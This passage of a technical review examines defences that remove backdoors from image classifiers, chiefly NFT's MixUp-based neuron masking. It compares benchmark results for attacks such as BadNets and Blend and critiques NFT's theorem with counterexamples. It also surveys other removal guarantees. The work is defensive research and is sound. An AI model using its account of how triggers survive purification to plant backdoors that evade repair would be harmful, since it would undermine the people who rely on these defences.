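| CutMix | 7.42 / 86.95% | 6.31 / 86.16% | 99.58 / 92.55% |
| AugMix | 6.13 / 87.85% | 5.17 / 86.56% | 100 / 92.66% |
| Cutout | 5.33 / 87.46% | 5.34 / 85.44% | 100 / 92.68% |
| RandAug | 35.35 / 61.96% | 4.83 / 82.36% | 58.48 / 80.72% |
| Adversarial images | 5.89 / 76.31% | 4.15 / 71.22% | 8.56 / 78.97% |

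Against BadNets and SIG, most of the other augmentations worked almost as well as MixUp. Blend is the only attack in the table for which the choice of augmentation determined whether the defence worked. CutMix, AugMix and Cutout left Blend fully working, although plain fine-tuning of the weights had reduced its success rate to 4.81 per cent.

The way Blend images are made may explain this result. A Blend image is 20 per cent trigger and 80 per cent original picture, which is the MixUp formula with λ = 0.8 and the trigger in place of the second picture. MixUp trains the network to keep most of its confidence in the main picture's label when something faint is laid over the picture. CutMix and Cutout change whole regions, so they never produce such an overlay. The resemblance is imperfect because Karim and colleagues used random noise as the Blend trigger, whereas MixUp adds photographs.

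Li, Lyu and colleagues reasoned the same way in 2021 but found the reverse for Blend, where Cutout weakened the backdoor and MixUp did not remove it.

### Why MixUp failed in 2021 and worked in NFT

The two experiments differ in almost every setting.

| | 2021 test of MixUp | NFT |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-16-1, a narrow network | PreActResNet-18 |
| Clean images | 2,500 | 500 |
| What training changes | all weights | one mask per neuron |
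| Updates | about 400, of which 80 at the full learning rate | about 400, with no reduction in the rate mentioned |
| Average ASR after plain fine-tuning | 37.4% (six attacks) | 6.0% (nine attacks) |
| ASR after MixUp, BadNets | 68.22% | 1.74% |
| ASR after MixUp, Trojan | 96.20% | 1.64% |
| ASR after MixUp, Blend | 99.11% | 0.31% |
| ASR after MixUp, SIG | 52.11% | 0.12% |

Plain fine-tuning also did far better in the NFT experiments than in 2021, so part of the gap has nothing to do with MixUp. But easier backdoors can't explain all of it, because MixUp left a higher average ASR than plain fine-tuning in 2021, whereas in the NFT experiments it improved on both plain fine-tuning and masks without MixUp.

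The learning rate is a plausible cause. In the 2021 test it fell so quickly that the network may not have finished adapting to the blends. A narrow network also has less capacity to fit them. Karim and colleagues found that NFT worked on VGG-16, EfficientNet and a small vision transformer, leaving WaNet and LIRA at 2.0 to 3.6 per cent, but all three networks are much larger than WRN-16-1.

The masks may also matter, because they can weaken a neuron's response to a trigger that doesn't appear in any blend of clean images. In another experiment consistent with this, Karim and colleagues added strong augmentation such as MixUp to RNP, which learns masks, and to FT-SAM, which changes all weights. Over four attacks, RNP's average ASR fell from 9.0 to 4.7 per cent, but FT-SAM's fell only from 3.7 to 3.1 per cent. The evidence is indirect, because FT-SAM had less room to improve and RNP also lost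 4 points of accuracy.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports fine-tuning all the weights with MixUp on the same backdoored networks that NFT repaired, an experiment that would settle the matter. Running NFT on WRN-16-1 would test the same question. Until someone runs one of these experiments, the effects of the masks, the learning rate and the network can't be separated, and the reversed results for Blend remain unexplained.

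The much weaker results that Dunnett and colleagues got with NFT itself also suggest that it depends on conditions its designers haven't identified.

### How much accuracy the repair itself costs

Papers usually measure the accuracy cost of a defence on the backdoored network alone. That figure combines two things: the cost of removing the backdoor, and whatever the defence does to any network, backdoored or not. *TARE* proposes running each defence on a "never-poisoned twin" as well, a network trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed. (BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins contained up to ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor.)

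The table compares the accuracy lost by backdoored networks and their twins, averaged over 11 runs with BadNets on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy lost by the one unpoisoned network in the NFT experiments. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative value is a gain.

| Defence | Backdoored network (TARE) | Twin (TARE) | Unpoisoned network (NFT experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|
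| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 1.93 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 2.50 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | 6.29 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 2.93 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | 1.23 |
| NFT | not tested | not tested | 1.11 |

I-BAU reduced accuracy more in the backdoor-free twins than in the backdoored networks, so the accuracy loss usually reported for it can't be attributed to removing a backdoor. Plain fine-tuning barely reduced the twins' accuracy.

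When Karim and colleagues applied NFT to an unpoisoned network, its accuracy fell by 1.11 points, from 95.21 to 94.10 per cent. This is about three-fifths of the 1.81 points that backdoored networks lost on average, so most of the accuracy loss from NFT would probably occur even if there were no backdoor to remove. The comparison is rough because they trained the unpoisoned network for 200 epochs and the backdoored ones for 250.

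NFT's lead also shrinks on the unpoisoned network, where it lost 0.12 points less than I-BAU, compared with an average of 2.85 points less on backdoored networks. The smaller difference matters more to an owner who repairs every model as a precaution, if most of those models are clean.

The two sets of experiments give very different results for some methods, partly because the loss in accuracy depends on how much clean data the defender has. *TARE* reports that Fine-Pruning lowers an unpoisoned network's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1 per cent of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

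A defence's effect on accuracy also depends on how accurate the backdoored network was to begin with. BackdoorBench trains its networks for WaNet and two other attacks without lowering the learning rate, so they start with unusually low accuracy and any further training tends to help them. Plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of WaNet's twins by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers changed one line of the configuration so that the learning rate fell, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points, and FT-SAM went from a gain of 2.14 points to a loss of 1.09. In NFT's own results, it lost between 0.9 and 2.6 points on each of the 14 attacks.

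### Which clean images the defender has

The NFT experiments used clean images from the same source as the training data, but a real defender may have to collect them elsewhere. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of the clean images affects seven defences, including plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM and ANP but not NFT.

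Each defence received the same number of images, equal to 5 per cent of the training set, and only the source of the images varied. "Reserved" images were set aside as in the NFT experiments. The others were CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness, images from a generative model, and ImageNet images reduced to CIFAR-10's size. The table shows clean accuracy after repairing a BadNets backdoor.

| Clean images | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | ANP |
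|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.72% | 90.20% | 89.03% |
| Altered brightness | 88.23% | 89.72% | 86.91% |
| Synthetic | 86.19% | 87.82% | 88.44% |
| From ImageNet | 76.42% | 79.66% | 82.74% |

The backdoor was removed in every case, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 3.23 per cent. However, using other images in place of the reserved ones reduced accuracy. Plain fine-tuning lost 12 points more accuracy with ImageNet images than with reserved ones. The loss was far greater on Tiny-ImageNet, where accuracy was 15.39 per cent after FT-SAM with synthetic images.

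New images sometimes helped to remove a backdoor. Against the Blend attack, plain fine-tuning worked poorly with clean images from the network's training data and better with new ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that new images move the weights further from their backdoored values. This would fit the idea that fine-tuning achieves little when the loss starts out small, and MixUp also raises that starting loss.

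ANP lost less accuracy than the fine-tuning methods on ImageNet images, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to ANP changing the network less. NFT might share this advantage because it also only scales the existing weights, but its soft masks can change many more neurons than ANP prunes.

Wei and colleagues also propose a partial remedy called Guided Input Calibration. Before the repair, the defender adjusts each image slightly so that the suspect network classifies it more confidently as its true class. With ImageNet images, this raised accuracy from 76.42 to 85.06 per cent after plain fine-tuning and from 79.66 to 86.99 per cent after FT-SAM, though ASR after FT-SAM also rose from 0.80 to 1.31 per cent. The method makes the images more familiar to the network, so it may counteract MixUp, which helps by making them less familiar.

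## Whether the MixUp loss bounds the loss on triggered inputs

Karim and colleagues give a theorem to explain why training on blends of clean images should remove a backdoor. It compares the MixUp loss with the ideal purification loss, which is the loss on triggered images with their true labels. If the MixUp loss is always the larger of the two, a defender who lowers it also lowers an upper bound on the ideal loss, without knowing the trigger. They claim that this bound holds for triggers up to a certain length. Two steps in their proof are wrong but easy to repair, and the repaired theorem applies only to triggers too weak to change the network's prediction.

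### What the theorem claims

The theorem concerns a network with two classes, labelled y = 1 (say, frogs) and y = 0 (aeroplanes). The network gives each image a single score f(x) and predicts "frog" when the score is positive. The logistic loss is

ℓ(y, f) = log(1 + eᶠ) − y·f

and g = eᶠ / (1 + eᶠ) is the probability that the network gives to "frog". A frog picture with a score of 4 gets a probability of 98.2 per cent and a loss of 0.018. If a trigger lowers the score to −4, the loss rises to 4.018.

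For N clean validation images, Theorem 1 reads

L_mix ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ, f(xᵢ + εᵢ) ) ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( yᵢ, f(xᵢ + ε) )

with εᵢ = Rᵢ · c_x · E[1 − λ] · √d and ε = the smallest of the εᵢ.

d is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and λ is the random mixing weight. The length of an image or trigger, written ‖x‖ or ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The constant c_x is chosen so that every image has length at least c_x√d. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value, and Rᵢ is the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the image. Since εᵢ is a number and xᵢ is a list of pixel values, "xᵢ + εᵢ" has to mean the image plus some perturbation of length εᵢ.

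Karim and colleagues conclude that the MixUp loss is an upper bound on the ideal purification loss as long as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. They say similar conclusions hold for the cross-entropy loss used with more than two classes, but they prove only the two-class case.

### The derivation

The proof approximates both losses with second-order expansions, which estimate a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there. The two approximations have the same form.

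For the triggered image, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the score is g − y, and its curvature is g(1 − g). If the trigger changes the score by Δ, the loss becomes approximately

ℓ(y, f(x)) + (g − y)·Δ + ½ g(1 − g)·Δ²

Close to x, the change in score is about ∇f(x)·δ, which can't exceed ‖∇f(x)‖·‖δ‖ in size. The loss on the triggered image is therefore at most

ℓ(y, f(x)) + ‖δ‖·|g − y|·‖∇f(x)‖ + ½ ‖δ‖²·g(1 − g)·‖∇f(x)‖²  (A)

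The treatment of the MixUp loss comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* They start from the fact that the logistic loss is linear in the label. The loss on a blend labelled 70 per cent frog and 30 per cent aeroplane equals 0.7 times its loss with the label "frog" plus 0.3 times its loss with the label "aeroplane". This lets them remove the mixed labels altogether. Each image keeps its own label and instead moves part of the way towards a random image r from the same set:

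L_mix = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ ℓ( yᵢ, f(xᵢ + a(r − xᵢ)) ) ], where a = 1 − λ

The rewriting makes small values of a more common, because an image's label counts for more in blends that contain more of that image. If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of a falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Next, they expand this expression around a = 0. They assume that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x and that the score has no curvature of its own, which is true almost everywhere for networks built from ReLU and max-pooling. They also assume that the images average to zero, so that r drops out of the first-order term. What remains is a change in score of −a·f(xᵢ). In other words, blending pulls each score towards zero. For a correctly classified image this always raises the loss. After dropping a further term that can't be negative, they have

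L_mix ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ + E[a]·|gᵢ − yᵢ|·|f(xᵢ)| + ½ E[a]²·gᵢ(1 − gᵢ)·f(xᵢ)² ]  (B)

where L_mix now stands for its second-order approximation.

By the definition of the cosine, |f(xᵢ)| = ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ · ‖xᵢ‖ · |Rᵢ|. Every image has norm at least c_x√d, so E[a]·|f(xᵢ)| is at least εᵢ·‖∇f(xᵢ)‖. Substituting this bound into (B) gives (A) with εᵢ in place of ‖δ‖. If the trigger's norm is at most the smallest εᵢ, the average loss on triggered inputs is therefore below the MixUp loss, within the accuracy of the two approximations.

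Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that the MixUp loss bounds the loss on adversarial examples. Their theorem is for the worst perturbation of each image, so it covers a fixed trigger as a special case.

If the score is a linear function of the image, the same result follows without approximation, by a short argument that neither paper gives. The logistic loss is convex in the score, so the average loss over many blends is at least the loss at the average score. With uniform λ and images that average to zero, the average score is two thirds of f(xᵢ). The MixUp loss is therefore at least as large as the loss the model would have if every score shrank by a third. This is about the most the theorem can guarantee for any model.

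### Conditions that NFT's version leaves out

Karim and colleagues state the theorem more generally than Zhang, Deng and colleagues do, and some of the missing conditions matter.

| | Zhang, Deng and colleagues | Karim and colleagues | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | those that classify every image in the set correctly | any network | For a misclassified image, the first-order term becomes negative |
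| Average of the images | zero (used in the proof) | not mentioned | An extra term appears, which may be negative |
| Cosine R | absolute value | with its sign | ε becomes negative |
| Average of 1 − λ, for uniform λ | 1/3 | 1/2 | ε comes out 1.5 times too large |

Because the formula is missing an absolute value, Theorem 1 as written covers no trigger once the network classifies a single aeroplane correctly. That aeroplane has a negative score and therefore a negative cosine, which makes the smallest εᵢ negative, and a trigger's length can't be negative. The absolute value was presumably dropped when the formula was copied, and restoring it fixes the problem.

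Correct classification is a mild condition, because a backdoored network gets nearly all clean images right. The condition on the average image is less certain to hold. For CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues subtract the average of each colour channel, which brings the average image close to zero, although individual pixel positions can still deviate. For traffic signs, their supplement lists no normalisation. Without it, pixel values are never negative, so the average image is far from zero and the first-order term no longer has a known sign.

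Both versions also require f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves this for ReLU networks without biases. With biases, the score has an extra term for them, like the −0.5 in the earlier worked example. The running averages in batch normalisation also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit ones. PreActResNet-18, the main network in the NFT experiments, uses batch normalisation throughout. The equation is therefore false for the networks that Karim and colleagues purified, and nobody has measured the size of the error.

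### Two faulty steps in NFT's proof

In a linear model, the change in score ∇f(x)·δ equals f(δ), the model's score for the trigger alone. Karim and colleagues also write f(δ) in their expansion for neural networks. This treats f(x + δ) as f(x) + f(δ), which isn't true of ReLU networks in general.

A network with two neurons and no biases is enough to show it. Let u₁ measure frog-like texture and u₂ the checkerboard, and let the score be

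f(u) = 4·max(0, u₁ − u₂) − 3·max(0, u₁)

| Input | u₁, u₂ | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 2, 0 | 2 | frog |
| Trigger alone | 0, 1 | 0 | undecided |
| Frog with trigger | 2, 1 | −2 | aeroplane |

Adding the separate scores gives 2 + 0 = 2, so the expansion in Karim and colleagues' proof implies that the trigger has no effect. In fact, the trigger reverses the model's prediction. One would expect this of an effective backdoor, since the attacker needs the trigger to override an image's other features, whatever the trigger would score on a blank background. The ordinary expansion gives the correct result, because the gradient at the clean frog is (1, −4) and the trigger therefore changes the score by −4, from 2 to −2.

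To get from f(δ) back to expression (A), Karim and colleagues make a second assumption, that the network's gradient at the trigger is no larger than its gradient at the clean image. They argue that the ideal loss is meant to produce a network that predicts the true label with or without the trigger, and that such a network must respond much less to the trigger than to the image. This describes a network that has already been successfully purified. A defender wants to know whether reducing the MixUp loss leads to such a network, and the proof comes close to assuming that it does.

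The assumption isn't sufficient either. In the two-neuron network, the gradient's length is at most 3 at the trigger and 4.1 at the clean frog, so the assumption holds, but the backdoor still works.

Neither step is necessary, because using ∇f(x)·δ from the start, as in the derivation above, gives (A) without f(δ) or any assumption about the gradient at δ. The repaired Theorem 1 is then the theorem of Zhang, Deng and colleagues applied to a fixed trigger. Its usefulness for backdoors depends on whether real triggers satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

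### Why a covered trigger is already harmless

The following calculation isn't in either paper, but it takes only one line. Near an image xᵢ, the score changes by at most ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ per unit of length. Moving the score to zero therefore takes a perturbation of length at least |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖, the linearised distance to the decision boundary. Because c_x√d is no larger than ‖xᵢ‖,

εᵢ ≤ E[1 − λ] · ‖xᵢ‖ · |Rᵢ| = E[1 − λ] · |f(xᵢ)| / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖

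With uniform λ, the radius εᵢ is at most a third of the distance to the boundary. With the factor of 1/2 that Karim and colleagues use, it would be at most half that distance.

Suppose a frog picture has a score of 4 and a gradient of length 2. Its linearised distance to the boundary is 2, so the theorem covers triggers of length 0.67 at most. Such a trigger can lower the score by 1.33, to 2.67. The probability of "aeroplane" rises from 1.8 to 6.5 per cent, and the network still predicts "frog". A trigger would have to be three times as long to change the prediction.

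The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε thus guarantees that the trigger is harmless, whatever the MixUp loss is. If the backdoor works, either the trigger is longer than ε or the score changes so abruptly between x and x + δ that the linear approximation fails. In both cases the theorem gives no information about the ideal loss.

The radius ε depends on the network, so purification could in principle enlarge it until it covers the trigger. Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest taking the radius at the network that minimises the MixUp loss, but they don't prove that minimising this loss makes the radius large enough to cover any given trigger. The triggers in the NFT experiments require a very large radius.

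The table gives rough lengths for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The 3×3 checkerboard replaces 27 values (nine pixels in three colours). If all of them changed from one extreme to the other, the length of the change would be √27, or about 5.2. Replacing average pixels gives a length of about 2.8. The image length is the distance from the average image, calculated using the standard deviation of about 0.20 per colour that Karim and colleagues list.

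| Quantity | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch, typical | 2.8 |
| Checkerboard patch, maximum | 5.2 |
| Blend (20 per cent noise) | 3.9 |
| Typical image | 11 |
| Radius ε if R = 1 | 3.7 |
| Radius ε if R = 0.061 | 0.23 |

A cosine can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed a third of an image's length. Even if a network's gradient pointed exactly along every image, the radius would be too small to cover the Blend trigger or the largest patch. To cover a typical patch, R would have to be at least 0.76 for every image. Dividing the pixel values by their standard deviation, as Karim and colleagues do, lengthens triggers and images by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change.

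In practice, R is probably far smaller than 0.061, a value that comes from an experiment in which Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a small network on 100 random points with ten coordinates each. Some of the points had a cosine above 0.8, but R is the minimum over all of them, so the lowest cosine determines the radius. For an image classifier with thousands of inputs, R also equals the distance to the decision boundary as a share of the image's length. Image classifiers are known to change their predictions after tiny perturbations, so this share is small. Karim and colleagues don't report R for any of their networks.

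### A low MixUp loss beside a working backdoor

No theorem of this kind could be true without the condition on length. Suppose the clean images differ only in u₁, which is 3 for frogs and −3 for aeroplanes, and u₂ is 0 for all of them. A linear model computes the score u₁ − w·u₂. The trigger adds 1 to u₂, which lowers the score by w, so w measures the strength of the backdoor. The table gives the two losses for equal numbers of frogs and aeroplanes, with uniform λ.

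| Weight w | Score of a frog with trigger | MixUp loss | Ideal purification loss | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 10 | −7 | 0.28 | 3.50 | 0.10 |

The MixUp loss is the same in every row because every blend of clean images has u₂ = 0, so the weight w has no effect on it. The ideal loss grows without limit as w increases, and the theorem remains true only because the radius shrinks. The radius covers the trigger, whose length is 1, only when w is 0 and there is no backdoor.

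The same problem appears in the exact second-order term that Zhang, Deng and colleagues derive before simplifying it. That term penalises the gradient only along the differences r − xᵢ between clean images. A large gradient in a direction where clean images hardly vary, such as a sharp checkerboard in one corner, adds almost nothing to the penalty. This is harder to see in the simplified version, which is written in terms of ‖∇f‖, because the dependence on direction is contained in the cosine R.

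Masks may still weaken a real backdoor through neurons that both clean and triggered images activate, but the theorem does not account for this. It applies in the same way to a network with trained masks and to one with freely chosen weights.

### Mixed labels keep the MixUp loss above zero

Even if the bound held for every trigger, it would be too loose to guarantee removal. A network can't reduce the MixUp loss to zero, because even the best prediction for a mixed label leaves some loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, calculated the minimum for uniform λ and a set with equally many images of each of C classes:

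L_mix ≥ (C − 1) / (2C)

For a blend of two classes, the MixUp loss is lowest when the prediction equals the mixed label, and it is then −λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ). Averaged over all values of λ, this is exactly 0.5. Pairs from the same class have an unmixed label, so their minimum loss is 0. A share (C − 1)/C of all pairs combines different classes, so the overall minimum is half that share, which is 0.25 for two classes and 0.45 for ten.

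Neither Liu, Wang and colleagues nor Karim and colleagues point out that even an ideal loss allows many triggered images to be misclassified after purification. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.693. An average ideal loss of 0.25 therefore allows up to 0.25 / 0.693 = 36 per cent of triggered images to be misclassified, if the true class receives a probability of almost one half on those images and almost one on all the others. For ten classes the maximum is 0.45 / 0.693 = 65 per cent, and with very many classes it approaches 72 per cent.

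These are the most errors the bound would permit, not a forecast. Even if the theorem had no gaps, a defender could reach the lowest possible MixUp loss and still have no guarantee that most triggered images in a ten-class problem get the right label. The SIG result is well within this limit. After NFT, nearly 45 per cent of SIG's triggered images still had the wrong label, which implies an ideal loss of at least 0.31.

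This calculation assumes a uniform λ, which matches the experiments as far as the sources show. Karim and colleagues followed the official MixUp code for CIFAR-10, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used α = 1 for that dataset, which makes λ uniform. A smaller α would lower the minimum, but only by making the blends more like ordinary images.

The minimum also shows a weakness in the expansion behind the theorem. Take a linear model that gives every frog a score of 10 and every aeroplane a score of −10. Its true MixUp loss is about 0.46, but the second-order approximation gives 0.001, because the slope and curvature of the loss are nearly zero for such confident predictions. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found the approximation close to the true loss for two small models trained on a toy dataset with two features. After ordinary training, a backdoored network is much more likely to resemble the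 overconfident linear model.

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that minimising the MixUp loss can produce errors even on clean data. One of its datasets has three points on a line, with class 1 at 0 and 2 and class 2 at 1. An equal blend of the outer points lands on the middle one but is labelled class 1. With α = 32, which makes nearly equal blends common, a trained network gave the middle point a 60 per cent probability of belonging to class 1. With α = 1 it classified all three points correctly, although α = 1 fails on other datasets constructed in the paper. Photographs seldom line up in this way, and on CIFAR-10 MixUp reached nearly the same accuracy on the original training images as ordinary training, even with α = 1,024.

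Training longer to reduce the MixUp loss further isn't a safe way to make up for the loose bound. When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with MixUp on CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs while the MixUp loss was still decreasing. The effect was worse with less data. They attribute this to the network memorising, late in training, blended images whose mixed labels don't match what the images show. NFT's run is far shorter, at about 400 updates, but a defender with a few hundred images would have little protection against memorisation in a longer run.

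### What the theorem supports, and how to test the rest

The mathematics does support the weaker claim that MixUp tends to make a network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured smaller gradients at points between training images in networks trained with MixUp. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020), the other analysis that Karim and colleagues cite, finds that MixUp reduces the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in the input. It also finds that MixUp acts like label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

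Experiments with adversarial examples partly agree. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which studies a variant that blends a network's internal features, also tests ordinary MixUp on CIFAR-10. It reports an accuracy of 36.32 per cent without MixUp and 71.51 per cent with it when the attacker computes each perturbation in a single step. Against a stronger attack that refines the perturbation over many steps, the new variant gave no significant improvement. Zhang, Deng and colleagues likewise say their theorem explains robustness to small attacks, which are typically single-step. These networks had trained with MixUp from the beginning, on full datasets and with all their weights free to change. Karim and colleagues don't report gradients, so it is unclear whether a few hundred updates to the masks of a finished network reduce its gradients to a similar degree.

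The paper doesn't report either of the theorem's two losses, although researchers who planted the trigger can compute both in minutes. Measuring them on the same network before and after purification would be the most direct test of the theorem.

The inequality almost certainly fails before purification. If a backdoored network gives the true class of a triggered image a probability of 0.1 per cent, the ideal loss on that image is 6.9. The overconfident linear model above has a MixUp loss of only 0.46, and a trigger that changed a frog's score from 10 to −10 would produce a loss of 10. Real networks are not linear and may well have higher MixUp losses, but those losses would have to be extremely high for the bound to hold.

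Finding that the inequality holds after purification would prove little. The MixUp loss can't fall below 0.45 with ten balanced classes, so any method that gives most triggered images their correct labels with reasonable confidence will satisfy the inequality, even one that doesn't use MixUp.

A more informative test would record both losses throughout training and check whether the ideal loss falls when the MixUp loss does. The best runs to check would be failed repairs, such as CutMix with learned masks, which barely affected the Blend backdoor, and MixUp with all weights free, which barely affected Trojan in the 2021 experiment. If the MixUp loss fell substantially in those runs while the ideal loss stayed high, then a low MixUp loss isn't what removes backdoors, and the masks, the training schedule or the networks must explain NFT's results. If the MixUp loss hardly moved, the idea behind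 the theorem would still hold as an empirical pattern, though without a proof.

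## Other theorems about removal and what they assume

NFT's theorem covers only triggers that are too weak to change the network's prediction. Other theorems about backdoors have stronger conclusions, but their assumptions rarely hold for a deep network or for a defender with only a few hundred clean images.

### Fine-tuning when the loss has a single minimum

If the loss has the right shape, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is certain to remove a backdoor. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved this while studying models that their owners keep updating. Suppose an attacker poisons a share α of the training data. Training then minimises

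L_α(θ) = α L_p(θ) + (1 − α) L₀(θ)

where L₀ is the loss on clean data and L_p is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. Let θ_α be the weights that minimise this sum and θ* the weights that minimise L₀ alone, which are those of a model that was never poisoned.

The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount (σ₀ for L₀ and σ_p for L_p). Such a loss has exactly one minimum. Under this assumption, poisoning can move the weights only a limited distance:

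‖θ_α − θ*‖ ≤ α ‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ₀)

The proof compares the gradient of L_α at θ_α and θ*. The gradient is zero at θ_α, and it equals α∇L_p(θ*) at θ* because the clean part has zero gradient there. The size of a strongly convex function's gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the distance to its minimum, so a small gradient at θ* means that θ_α is close to θ*.

Fine-tuning on clean data starts at θ_α and can only end at θ*. With a learning rate of 1/(σ₀t) at update t, the theorem puts the number of updates needed to come within ε of θ* at

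αγ_p / ( ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ₀) )

where γ_p limits how fast the slope of L_p can change. The exact count isn't reliable. The proof starts from a standard result about the squared distance to the minimum but leaves out the square, so the count should grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The weights still approach θ*.

The linear model from the previous section, with the score u₁ − w·u₂, shows how fine-tuning can fail without strong convexity. Every clean image has u₂ = 0, so the clean loss does not depend on w, and fine-tuning leaves the backdoor weight unchanged. Weight decay would make the loss strongly convex and drive w to zero, but slowly. With a decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and NFT's learning rate and momentum, a weight of 10 would fall to about 8.2 in NFT's 400 updates and would need about 4,600 updates to reach 1. The loss of a deep network also has many separate minima, and a backdoored network that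 classifies clean images almost perfectly may already be at one of them.

Li and colleagues also tested deep networks, mainly a small ResNet-9. They planted BadNets, Blend and WaNet backdoors, then updated the networks up to 15 times on clean images that they altered a little more each time. ASR fell from update to update, as the theorem predicts. The theorem's bound on the number of updates also rises with α, but backdoors from very heavy poisoning disappeared faster than those from moderate poisoning. Training four times as long at each update helped little. Li and colleagues suspect that the weights were stuck in a local minimum, which a strongly convex loss doesn't have.

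The learning rate mattered much more. A constant rate of 0.5 pushed ASR below 50 per cent after one update, but after 15 updates CIFAR-10 accuracy had dropped from 92 to 60 per cent. A rate that rose to 0.5 and then fell to 0 was about as effective against the backdoors and kept accuracy at 91 per cent. This makes it more plausible that the learning rate explains part of the difference between NFT and the 2021 test of MixUp. However, these updates used 25,000 clean images, fifty times as many as NFT had.

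### Limiting the influence of poisoned images with noise

Someone who trains a network from scratch on suspect data can limit how much any one image affects the result. DP-InstaHide, the 2021 method of Borgnia and colleagues, averages k images with equal weights and adds random noise η to every pixel:

z = (x₁ + … + x_k)/k + η

The noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale σ. Let M(D) be the random set of T blends made from a dataset D, and let D′ be the same dataset with one image removed. For any set U of possible outcomes,

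P[ M(D) ∈ U ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′) ∈ U ], with ε ≤ T/(kσ)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. This property is called differential privacy. One image can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The theorem assumes a scale on which the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1.

To prove the bound on ε, Borgnia and colleagues separate the blends that contain a given image from those that don't. The image affects only the first group. In each of those blends it has a weight of 1/k, so replacing it shifts the average by at most 1/k. With the noise added, that shift changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^(1/(kσ)). These factors multiply over T blends, which gives the bound.

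They then apply an earlier theorem that turns privacy into protection against poisoning. If J is the attacker's expected cost, a non-negative measure of how far the trained model is from doing what the attacker wants, an attacker who changes l images can't push it below

J(D′) ≥ e^(−lε) · J(D)

The guarantee is weak at realistic values, which the paper doesn't put into this inequality. For k = 4, T = 50,000 and σ = 16/255 (the noise level that completely stopped the Witches' Brew attack when combined with MaxUp), a sharper formula in the same theorem gives an ε of about 210. This formula accounts for how rarely each image appears in a blend. A single poisoned image could then reduce the attacker's cost by a factor of e²¹⁰, which is no protection. To guarantee that one poisoned image can't do more than halve the cost, σ would have to be about 1.6 on every pixel value, although two entire images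 differ by at most 1 in total. Borgnia and colleagues note that the defence works better in practice than in theory, because differential privacy covers the worst case.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to repairing a backdoored model, because it limits the influence only of the images that are blended. A defender like NFT's blends clean images, after the poisoned ones have already shaped the weights. The bound also grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero, so MixUp without noise has no such guarantee even during training.

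### Bounding the attack success rate with adversarial examples

A bound on ASR itself is possible without any assumption about the network's shape. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, start from a set S of perturbations, such as all changes of at most 0.2 to any pixel value. Let R_bd be the ASR on the clean validation images after adding the trigger, leaving out images of the target class. Let R_adv be the share of the same images that the purified network misclassifies under at least one perturbation in S. If the trigger's change to every image belongs to S, then

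R_bd ≤ R_adv

because the trigger is one of the perturbations that R_adv takes into account. I-BAU relies on the same reasoning with one perturbation for all images. Here each image has its own, so the bound also covers triggers that vary from image to image.

The bound is very loose. Most networks have many adversarial examples unrelated to any backdoor, and training a network to resist them all lowers its clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues therefore compare the purified network with the original backdoored one. Suppose the trigger worked on an image before the repair and still works afterwards. Both networks then assign the triggered image to the same wrong class, which makes it a "shared" adversarial example. R_sub counts only shared examples for images on which the trigger originally worked, and all adversarial examples for the remaining images. This gives

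R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv

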